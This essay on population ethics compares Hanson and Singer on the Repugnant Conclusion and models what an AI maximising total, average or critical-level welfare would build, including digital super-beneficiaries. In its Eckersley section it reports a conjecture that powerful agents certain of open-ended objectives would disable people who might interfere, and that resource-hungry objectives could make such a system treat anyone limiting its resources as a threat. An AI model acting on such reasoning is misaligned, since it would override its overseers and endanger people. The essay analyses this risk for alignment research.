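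*In Praise of Low Needs*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, says more about what he wants from the future. He estimates that humanity has multiplied its ability to achieve its ends by a factor of about ten million since it began. Three more leaps of that size would be enough to settle one in a thousand stars in the observable universe, each with as many rich people as Earth has now. Ten more would require one humanlike creature for every atom. Hanson fears that rich societies will turn from basic needs to self-fulfilment, lose their taste for disruptive growth, and leave the universe empty. He grants that there are issues about the quality of the lives that might fill it, but he worries mostly "about the difference between life and death".

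Someone could share that worry and still reject the Repugnant Conclusion, because a universe full of life might be better than a dead one but no better than a smaller, much happier population. The post never compares the full universe with the smaller population. Readers have credited Hanson with calling the opposite of the Repugnant Conclusion repugnant, but he doesn't say this in the post they were discussing.

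When pressed in the online exchange on whether he favoured a future of ems, Hanson first replied that it depends on the alternative. He then compared two worlds. In one, humanity goes on without ems, and in the other there are also trillions of ems, whose lives are worth living and about as good as those of the humans. He said the second sounded good to him, but added that this wasn't a realistic choice because nobody gets to decide between such different futures.

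| Comparison | Smaller population | Larger population |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's | 10 billion humans at 50 | the same humans at 50, and 10 trillion ems at 50 |
| Mere addition | 10 billion humans at 50 | the same humans at 50, and 10 trillion ems at 0.1 |
| Repugnant Conclusion | 10 billion humans at 50 | 10 trillion ems at 0.1, and no humans |

The numbers are only illustrations. In Hanson's comparison, nobody loses anything and the newcomers live as well as the people who were already there, so even an average utilitarian has no objection. The second row is closer to what his critics fear, but his view that extra lives worth living are good would lead him to approve of it too. To accept the third row, he would need another premise about how much quality of life we may give up to have more people. The total view supplies one, because with 10 trillion ems the total in that row is 1 trillion,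 against 500 billion for the humans alone. Hanson doesn't rely on the total view, however. Like many economists, he usually judges outcomes by how far people get what they want.

Hanson also presents much of his work as prediction. In a passage that Econlib (2013) quotes, he expects morality to become more like that of traditional farmers again, and less like that of today's rich industrial societies. A reader there objected that what our descendants will believe is a separate question from what is right. The same objection applies to the ems, because the fact that competition would produce them is no evidence that they would be good to have. Hanson told his online critic that he was mainly trying to predict what happens with little regulation, and that people who dislike the result can use the analysis to look for policies that would change it.

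### Does wanting to live make a life good?

Hanson's case for poor lives depends heavily on the fact that poor people want to go on living. In a 2002 essay defending meat-eating, he reasoned the same way about farm animals, which would not exist if nobody bought meat and do not seem to want to die. The problem with using this test to find the neutral level is that someone can stay alive because she fears death, because her children need her or because she hopes things will improve. None of these reasons shows that her life so far has been good for her.

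A reader of Overcoming Bias illustrated the problem with an example. If we convinced everyone that people who kill themselves go to hell forever, nobody would want to kill themselves. By the test of wanting to live, all their lives would then be worth living, however badly we abused them. Hanson could answer that this fear rests on a false belief, and that we should ask what people would want if they knew the facts. Hare took this approach, and it led Singer to ask what there is reason to want.

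Evidence about how people feel is mixed. According to Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017), surveys show that people living in poverty do not share the romantic view that one can be just as happy with very little. This counts against the view that poverty hardly matters, but a life can be much less satisfying than a rich person's and still be well worth living. Astral Codex Ten roughly estimates that about 10 percent of people have lives that are bad on balance, with similar numbers from India. If that is roughly right, Hanson is correct about most of the world's poor. The blog acknowledges that it is odd for a rich country and a much poorer one to have similar results, and suggests that people may be judging themselves against their neighbours.

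Self-reports also depend on what we ask. Graham and Nikolova (2013) distinguish how people evaluate their lives from how they feel from day to day, and find that people gaining more control over their lives can evaluate them positively and still have negative feelings. A hedonist such as Singer would go by the feelings, while Hanson's approach gives more weight to the evaluation. So the same population could be above the neutral level by one standard and below it by the other.

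In *Narrative Self-Deception*, Vinding draws on Hanson's own work to argue against relying on such evaluations. Hanson and Kevin Simler argue in *The Elephant in the Brain* that people routinely deceive themselves about their motives, and Vinding asks whether they also deceive themselves about how good their lives are. He cites a pilot study in which the philosopher Thomas Metzinger signalled students on their phones at random moments and asked whether they would relive the experience they had just had. On average, they said no 72 percent of the time. Metzinger acknowledges the limits of these data.

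Not wanting to relive an experience is weak evidence that it was bad. Another reader of Overcoming Bias, sympathetic to Hanson, says he would gladly skip a dull flight in the middle of a long life. But if he were going to die right after landing, he would much rather have those last few hours than die before take-off, even in an uncomfortable seat with his ears popping. His choice depends on what else he has to look forward to, and the students may likewise have declined to repeat an ordinary moment because they expected better ones.

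Hanson's theory of self-deception also creates a more direct difficulty for him. He told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Why we have to lie to ourselves*, that the conscious mind is more like a press secretary than a president. It gives other people acceptable explanations for decisions it didn't make. If so, a person's determination to stay alive may come from parts of her mind that take no input from her conscious experience. A utilitarian who cares about experience then has no reason to treat that determination as evidence of how good her experience is.

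### Minds selected to cling to life

Emulations make this worry more serious, because whoever copies them can choose which minds to copy. Robson and Samuelson (2009), in *The Evolutionary Optimality of Decision and Experienced Utilities*, show that evolution may do best by giving creatures one set of utilities that guides their choices and another that describes how they feel. Natural selection acts on what creatures do, not on how they feel about it, and competition among emulations would do the same much faster.

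Suppose a firm can copy either of two ems who do equally good work. One feels mildly content, at +5, but sometimes asks to stop. The other feels wretched, at −5, but has such a strong drive to continue that she never asks to stop. The firm may well prefer the second. If it makes a trillion copies of her, they all pass the test of wanting to live, but their total welfare under total utilitarianism is −5 trillion. Singer would have to call this a catastrophe, far worse than Z, where everyone is at least slightly above neutral.

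In *The Age of Em*, Hanson points out that happier workers tend to be more productive today, which would give firms a reason to copy contented minds. That makes the wretched em less likely, but the evidence comes from human workers, and many generations of selection could weaken the link between happiness and productivity. Critics have also objected to the amount of death in his scenario, since firms would routinely create copies for a short task and then end them. Hanson answered that any competitive world contains a great deal of death if we define death broadly enough, and that individuals would not necessarily live in frequent terror of it. That would depend more on their psychology and how they think about ending. An em who regards the end of a short-lived copy as no worse than forgetting an afternoon might not mind it.

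This last reply is plausible about fear, but it shows a problem with using preferences as the standard. If selection can produce ems who do not mind ending, it can presumably also produce ems who do not mind being miserable, or who do mind but carry on anyway. Hanson could accept that such lives are good because the ems choose them. Or he could require that the ems also feel reasonably well, but then wanting to live is only evidence about welfare, and the more strongly selection has shaped that desire, the weaker the evidence is.

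### Two routes, two premises

Singer's argument requires that happiness in separate lives adds up on one scale without limit. If it does, he needs no special view of poverty, because he can stipulate that the people in Z are slightly happy on balance. Hanson's argument requires that wanting to live is a good guide to whether a life is worth living. If it is, we can be fairly confident that a vast, poor population would contain a great deal of good, but we could not yet say that it would be better than a smaller, much happier one. To show that, Hanson would need Singer's premise or something like it, perhaps that enough satisfied desires to live outweigh any number of richer lives.

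Singer's old debit view conflicts with Hanson's idea that creating trillions of ems who want to live, and letting them live, makes the world better. On the debit view, each new desire counts as a debit and fulfilling it only cancels that debit, so the result is no better than never creating the ems. McMahan's objection to Singer therefore helps Hanson, because if acquiring and fulfilling a desire can be a positive good for a person, it can be one for an em too. Singer has since solved the problem differently. He no longer counts desires at all, so he would ask whether Hanson's ems are happy.

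## An AI system told to maximise total welfare

A powerful enough AI system might be able to bring about the futures that Singer and Hanson can only judge. Engineers often give AI systems an objective function, a formula that scores outcomes, and the system looks for the action with the highest expected score. If the formula were a sum of welfare, the system would choose Z over A whenever it had both options. But it could never have both on Earth, which has far too few resources for Z. To predict what the system would do, we have to work out which population gives the largest sum for the resources it has.

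### The best population for fixed resources

Suppose the system has a fixed stock of resources, R, and shares it equally among n people. Each person gets r = R/n and has welfare u(r), so total welfare is n × u(R/n).

Adding one more person contributes u(r) to the total. The system has to take her share, r, from everyone else, and each unit they lose costs them u′(r), the welfare that one more unit of resources brings. The addition therefore costs about r × u′(r). The total is largest when the gain and the cost are equal:

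u(r) = r u′(r).

Calculus gives the same answer, since the derivative of n u(R/n) with respect to n is u(r) − r u′(r).

Extra resources usually do less for someone who already has plenty. One simple formula with this property is u(r) = ln(r/s), where ln is the natural logarithm and s is the amount of resources that keeps a person at the neutral level. Here u′(r) = 1/r, so r u′(r) = 1. The best share therefore satisfies ln(r/s) = 1, so r is about 2.72s. An online post, *Logarithms and Total Utilitarianism*, uses this case to argue that the total view gives better results in practice than its reputation suggests.

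The table assumes a stock that could keep ten billion people exactly at the neutral level.

| People | Resources each | Welfare each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10s | 2.30 | 2.30 billion |
| 3.68 billion | 2.72s | 1.00 | 3.68 billion |
| 8 billion | 1.25s | 0.22 | 1.79 billion |
| 9.9 billion | 1.01s | 0.01 | 0.10 billion |

The last row is closest to Z and has the lowest total of the four. Almost all of its resources go on bringing people up to zero welfare.

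Other curves give similar results. Greaves's *Optimum population size* finds that, for a family of curves economists often use, the best share is between about 1.5 and 2.25 times the neutral amount. Greaves follows Huemer in distinguishing the Repugnant Conclusion from a "practical" version, the claim that for any feasible outcome there is a better feasible one where nobody's welfare is above some tiny level. The total view implies the practical version only under quite special and unrealistic assumptions about how welfare depends on population size.

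This is only partly reassuring. On the logarithmic curve, the people in the best population are at level 1, far worse off than they could be, since someone with 100 times the neutral amount has a welfare of 4.6. The best share also doesn't depend on R, so if the system doubled its resources, it would double the number of people and leave each of them at level 1.

In the third row, a system that started with eight billion people could double the total by having 3.68 billion instead. This raises a different worry, because the model scores the world at a single moment and so gives the same score whether the other 4.32 billion died or were never born. A sum over whole lives would count the happiness that the dead lose, but on the total view new people could make up for that loss, as in Singer's discussion of replaceable beings.

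### When extra people pay for themselves

The calculation assumes that a person needs some resources before their life is worth living. Suppose instead that u(r) = √r, so that a person with no resources has zero welfare. Total welfare is then √(Rn), which keeps growing as n grows, so the system would create as many people as it could, even though each person's welfare would shrink towards zero.

The economists Renstrom and Spataro claim that economic models with classical utilitarianism are likely to produce vast populations near the neutral level. They argue that when extra resources bring diminishing returns, N + 1 people sharing a stock have a higher total welfare than N people sharing it. This is true if a person with no resources has a welfare of zero or more, but not on the logarithmic curve, where the total falls once the population passes 3.68 billion.

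Resources might also grow with the population, because people work. A commenter on the logarithm post suggests a case in which n people have n + √n units of resources between them, and each needs one unit to reach the neutral level. A million people then get 1.001 units each and have a total welfare of about 1,000. A trillion people get 1.000001 units each and have a total welfare of about a million. Each newcomer covers her own basic needs and adds a little more, so total welfare is again highest when the population is as large as possible and everyone is barely above the neutral level.

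Greaves describes a model by the economist Partha Dasgupta that tracks population and savings over time. If doubling both workers and capital doubles output, the best population can grow exponentially forever. On a finite planet, doubling both would eventually produce less than double the output. The best population then approaches a constant size, and each person consumes the same multiple of the neutral amount as in the fixed-resource case.

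An AI system could move the result closer to Z or further from it. If machines did all the work, extra people would produce nothing and the fixed-resource calculation would apply. If the extra people were software that earned enough to cover the cost of running it, like Hanson's emulations, the system could end up much closer to Z.

### Average and critical-level objectives

With a fixed stock of resources, a system that maximised average welfare would give everything to one person. In a real economy, average welfare peaks at a larger population because, as Greaves notes, a tiny society can't support doctors, teachers or printers. But that reason for having more people would disappear if machines could do these jobs.

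A critical-level objective subtracts c from each person's welfare, so the condition for the best share becomes u(r) − c = r u′(r). On the logarithmic curve this gives r = s × e¹⁺ᶜ, where e is about 2.72. This table uses the same stock as before.

| Objective | Resources each | People | Welfare each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 2.72s | 3.68 billion | 1 |
| Critical level of 1 | 7.39s | 1.35 billion | 2 |
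| Critical level of 2 | 20.1s | 498 million | 3 |
| Average | the whole stock | 1 | 23 |

*Rationalizable Solutions to Pure Population Problems* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1997) points out that a higher critical level always makes the best population smaller. On this curve, raising c by one point divides the population by e and leaves everyone one point better off. Designers therefore have to choose a critical level, and their choice determines how well people live. As with the total view, further growth in resources would add people without making anyone better off.

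### Choosing the kind of mind

In these examples, equal shares give the largest sum only because everyone gets the same welfare from the same resources. A system that could build new minds could make some that get more welfare from those resources, and it would build the most efficient kind.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) assumes that a suitably designed AI could be conscious and lists ways in which minds running on computers could be far more efficient than humans. The energy that sustains one human for a month might sustain ten digital minds for a year. Fast hardware could fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year.

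Digital minds might also feel more pleasure than we do. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose every chance of reproducing, while no single meal improves its chances by nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains more intense than our greatest pleasures, and a designer of digital minds would not have to copy this imbalance.

If welfare consists in getting what one wants, a system can produce it with the fewest resources by building minds that want very little. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a mind that wants at least fourteen stars to exist. Many philosophers would deny that satisfying such a preference makes a life go well. Shulman and Bostrom answer that a digital mind could instead want love, knowledge and achievement, and find close equivalents of them in virtual reality. The theory of welfare that designers write into the objective therefore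 strongly affects what the system would build.

The best size for a mind depends on whether its welfare grows faster or more slowly than the resources it uses. Suppose a mind that uses k times the resources of a human mind has kᵖ times the welfare, and the system has enough resources for a million human-sized minds. Totals in the table are in units of one human's welfare.

| Resources for each mind (human = 1) | Number of minds | Total if p = 0.5 | Total if p = 1.5 |
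|---|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 1 trillion | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| 1 million | 1 | 1,000 | 1 billion |

If p is below 1, the system should make minds as small as it can. Shulman and Bostrom remark that insects may then already have a greater total capacity for welfare than humanity. If p is above 1, the system should put all its resources into a few giant minds. Human-sized minds would be best only if something special happened at our size, which Shulman and Bostrom find somewhat unlikely.

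The trillion slight minds, each with a thousandth of a human's welfare, are a version of Z that the system would have the resources to create. Bringing them up to the neutral level takes almost no resources, so the limit that kept the human population's welfare well above zero no longer applies. The total is also very sensitive to errors in estimating each mind's welfare. If the system had overestimated it by two thousandths of a human's, the true total would be minus one billion. A system that searched through many designs would be prone to this mistake, because it would be more likely to choose a design whose welfare it had overestimated.

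### The utility monster

The single giant mind is Nozick's Utility Monster. Digital minds weaken Parfit's objection that nobody can imagine such a life. Parfit wanted us to picture Z by imagining one life and then supposing that there are very many. We can picture a mind that lives through a million good years in the same way, starting from one good year.

Shulman and Bostrom use the politer term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly good at turning resources into its own welfare. They say that if such beings already existed, a simple utilitarian view would require us to give them everything and let humanity perish once we were no longer useful to them.

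A person-affecting objective would give the system no reason to create super-beneficiaries, and a reason not to if they would harm existing people. This would help only until they existed, because their gains would then count like anyone else's. The system could also have a reason to speed up an existing digital mind, since that would benefit an existing individual without creating anyone.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the paper conflates two ways of outweighing humans. Some of the paper's examples involve one being with an enormous capacity for welfare, and others involve a great many beings with ordinary capacities. Total utilitarianism treats both alike, but its critics can distinguish between them. On Nebel's two-part measure of welfare, for instance, a single mind with an enormous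 capacity for knowledge and friendship could outweigh us if it had both in abundance, but no number of minds with only trivial pleasures could.

Shulman and Bostrom would prefer a compromise to either extreme.

| Policy | Share for super-beneficiaries | Share for humans |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | 100% |
| B | 100% | none |
| C | 99.99% | 0.01% |

On the total view, C is about 99.99 percent as good as B. It may also be more than 90 percent as good as A from an ordinary human point of view, because digital minds could make the world enormously richer. If resources grew a billionfold, humanity's share under C would be a hundred thousand times what it has now.

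This is a good reason for people with different values to agree on C in advance. But a system that maximised the sum would still choose B over C, because B has the higher score. To get C, designers would have to build the compromise into the objective or limit what the system may do.

### Eckersley's case against a fixed objective

The computer scientist Peter Eckersley thought that choosing between total, average and critical-level formulas would not solve the problem. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), he argued from Arrhenius's impossibility theorems that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have an objective function in the strict sense. Because people disagree about which of the theorems' conditions to give up, he thought it irresponsible for designers to pick one and build that choice in.

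He was also referring to systems that are not superintelligent. Software that allocates doctors' time and laboratory tests already trades off how long people live, how well they live and whether they can have children. The same problem affects existing measures such as the quality-adjusted life year, which the UK's National Health Service uses to compare treatments.

Mixing several goals into one formula doesn't help. Suppose we add average welfare to total welfare divided by ten billion. With ten billion people, the two parts count equally. With ten trillion, the total counts a thousand times as much as the average, which hardly affects the result.

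Eckersley proposed uncertain objectives instead. In one version, the system can leave some comparisons open, and he proved that it must leave at least two open in each cycle. The earlier example with populations P, Q, R, S and T shows why one is not enough. Suppose the system leaves open only whether R is at least as good as Q. The other four comparisons make Q at least as good as P, P at least as good as T, T at least as good as S, and S better than R. By transitivity, Q is better than R, which settles the comparison that was meant to stay open.

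In the other version, the system assigns a probability to each possible ranking. Every complete ranking gets at least one of the five comparisons wrong, so the five probabilities of error add up to at least 100 percent, and at least one of them must be 20 percent or more. In general, at least one comparison in a cycle of n has an error probability of 1/n or higher.

Such a system still has to act. Eckersley suggests that it could choose the option most likely to be best if it is far enough ahead of the next one, and otherwise ask a human. It could also do nothing, choose at random or look for a clearly better option. He admits that none of these is ideal.

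### How far the theorems support him

An uncertain objective does not satisfy Arrhenius's conditions, because each requires a definite verdict. Eckersley treats leaving a comparison open as a milder failure than getting it wrong. That is reasonable when deciding what to believe, but less helpful when deciding what to do. In the version of Arrhenius's theorem about choice, every option is wrong whether or not the agent is uncertain.

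The theorems imply that every fixed objective has some unwelcome consequence, but not that a fixed objective is worse than an uncertain one. To conclude that designers should not use a fixed objective, Eckersley also needs his premise that nobody knows which consequence to accept and that there is no political agreement about it. This premise is very plausible, but it would support caution even without Arrhenius's theorems, because two consistent theories with equally good arguments behind them would be enough reason for caution.

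Asking humans is also an imperfect safeguard. If the system asked for approval before each move in the spectrum argument, many people would approve the first move, and if they judged every later move in the same way, they would end up approving a population like Z. Eckersley recognises that people can approve a chain of decisions with bad results. To prevent this, the system would have to show its supervisors where the whole series leads.

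His other argument starts from the worry among researchers that almost any ambitious goal gives a system a reason to disable people who might interfere with it. Eckersley conjectures, but does not prove, that powerful agents certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always do this, and that agents with uncertain objectives will do it only if the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. That exception could apply here, because total and critical-level objectives both favour having more resources. A system unsure which of them is right could still see anyone who wanted to limit its resources as a threat to both.

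### Aliman and Kester's reply

Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, think the theorems do not apply to a ranking that takes into account the mental states of the people who construct it. Most people are repelled by the thought of Z, but total utilitarianism counts only the welfare of the people in Z. Aliman and Kester call this omission the "perspectival fallacy of utility assignment". They propose that society score whole transitions, including the starting point, the action and the outcome, and revise the scores as its views and scientific knowledge change.

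They point out that people already living in a population like Z might find it repugnant to move to A, since the move could involve most of them dying out or even a genocide. This is a good reason not to give a powerful system an objective based only on outcomes, because the eight billion people in the fixed-resource example would certainly care how the system reduced their number.

But it doesn't answer Arrhenius. His conditions apply when other things are equal, which excludes a difference such as genocide. And if we ask a single group of people to rank P, Q, R, S and T, the five comparisons still form a cycle. Their feelings may explain which condition they reject, but they must reject at least one or rank the populations inconsistently. If the ranking can vary between societies, different societies can reject different conditions.

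### Uncertainty, fair procedures and delay

Someone who is unsure which population axiology is true could give each theory a probability and maximise expected value. In a 2017 paper, Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord showed that as the number of lives at stake grows, this method's recommendations increasingly match those of the total and critical-level views, even for someone who thinks those views are unlikely.

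Suppose designers are 99 percent confident in the average view and 1 percent confident in the total view. To put the two on a common scale, they divide total welfare by ten billion, so population A scores 100 on both. A version of Z with 10¹⁶ people at level 0.1 scores 0.1 on the average view and 100,000 on the total view. Its expected score is about 1,000, ten times A's.

If the designers move another 1 percent of their confidence from the average view to a theory with a critical level of 10, the result reverses. The total and critical-level theories together act like a single theory with a critical level of 5, and Z scores far below zero. A large enough population with welfare just above 5 could still beat A. This way of handling uncertainty therefore produces another fixed formula, with a Repugnant Conclusion at a higher level of welfare. Shulman and Bostrom think it more plausible that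 uncertainty should lead us to reserve at least some resources for existing humans, even if we think it likely that super-beneficiaries would use them better.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has proposed that machines should start out unsure what people want and treat human behaviour as evidence about it. Such a machine has a reason to accept correction, because a correction tells it more about its goal. Eckersley objects that if the machine ends up with one complete ranking, that ranking will still violate one of Arrhenius's conditions. He also worries that learning from people who are alive now could build in a person-affecting view, since future people have no behaviour to observe. Nobody would then have chosen the machine's position on whether to create new people.

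The philosopher Iason Gabriel has suggested that the task is to find principles that people can accept as fair despite their moral disagreements, rather than to find the true moral theory. Designers could then build a system without first settling whether Z is better than A. However, a fair procedure needs a list of participants. If digital minds can vote and can copy themselves, whoever makes the most copies will win. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who creates copies might have to share a single vote with them. That would protect the procedure, but it would also give a large population no more say than a small one, and whether a larger population should count for more is close to the question in dispute.

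Designers could also leave the matter open by forbidding a system to create large numbers of new minds without human permission. Some views count delay as a loss, and Shulman and Bostrom note that those who value good new lives could regard a permanent failure to create super-beneficiaries as a catastrophe. A temporary limit is much easier to defend, because we could still create such minds later, whereas creating them now may be hard to reverse and they would have claims of their own.

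### What language models say about such questions

Language models learn mainly from text and human feedback. Their answers to moral questions are not evidence about which objective would be right, and do not reliably show what a model would do with power. The answers are still worth studying because people already ask these models for advice.

*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) tested 15 models on utilitarian dilemmas. It separated impartial beneficence, which is caring about strangers as much as about those close to us, from instrumental harm, which is harming some people to benefit others more. The models tended to strongly endorse impartial beneficence and strongly reject instrumental harm, a combination that matched neither the general public nor any standard moral theory. A system that maximised total welfare would accept both, so these models did not answer like total utilitarians.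 But we can't infer from these two categories how the models would compare A with Z.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) studies whether AI assistants pick up traits from fictional characters that resemble them. Its grading instructions warn that many answers on population ethics first call the question contested and then take a position anyway. An opening disclaimer is therefore poor evidence that a model has left the question open.

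*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked models to compare outcomes and calculated a utility for each outcome from their answers. Saving two humans had a utility of 2.27, saving sixty humans 2.91 and saving sixty orcas 1.95, apparently all for the small model Qwen3.5 9B. If utility rose linearly with the number of humans saved, saving nobody would have a utility of about 2.25, more than saving sixty orcas. The model's answers therefore don't fit a simple sum, though they concern saving lives, not creating them. The study also reports a gap between the calculated utilities and how models behave, so even a model whose answers fit a sum might not act to maximise it.
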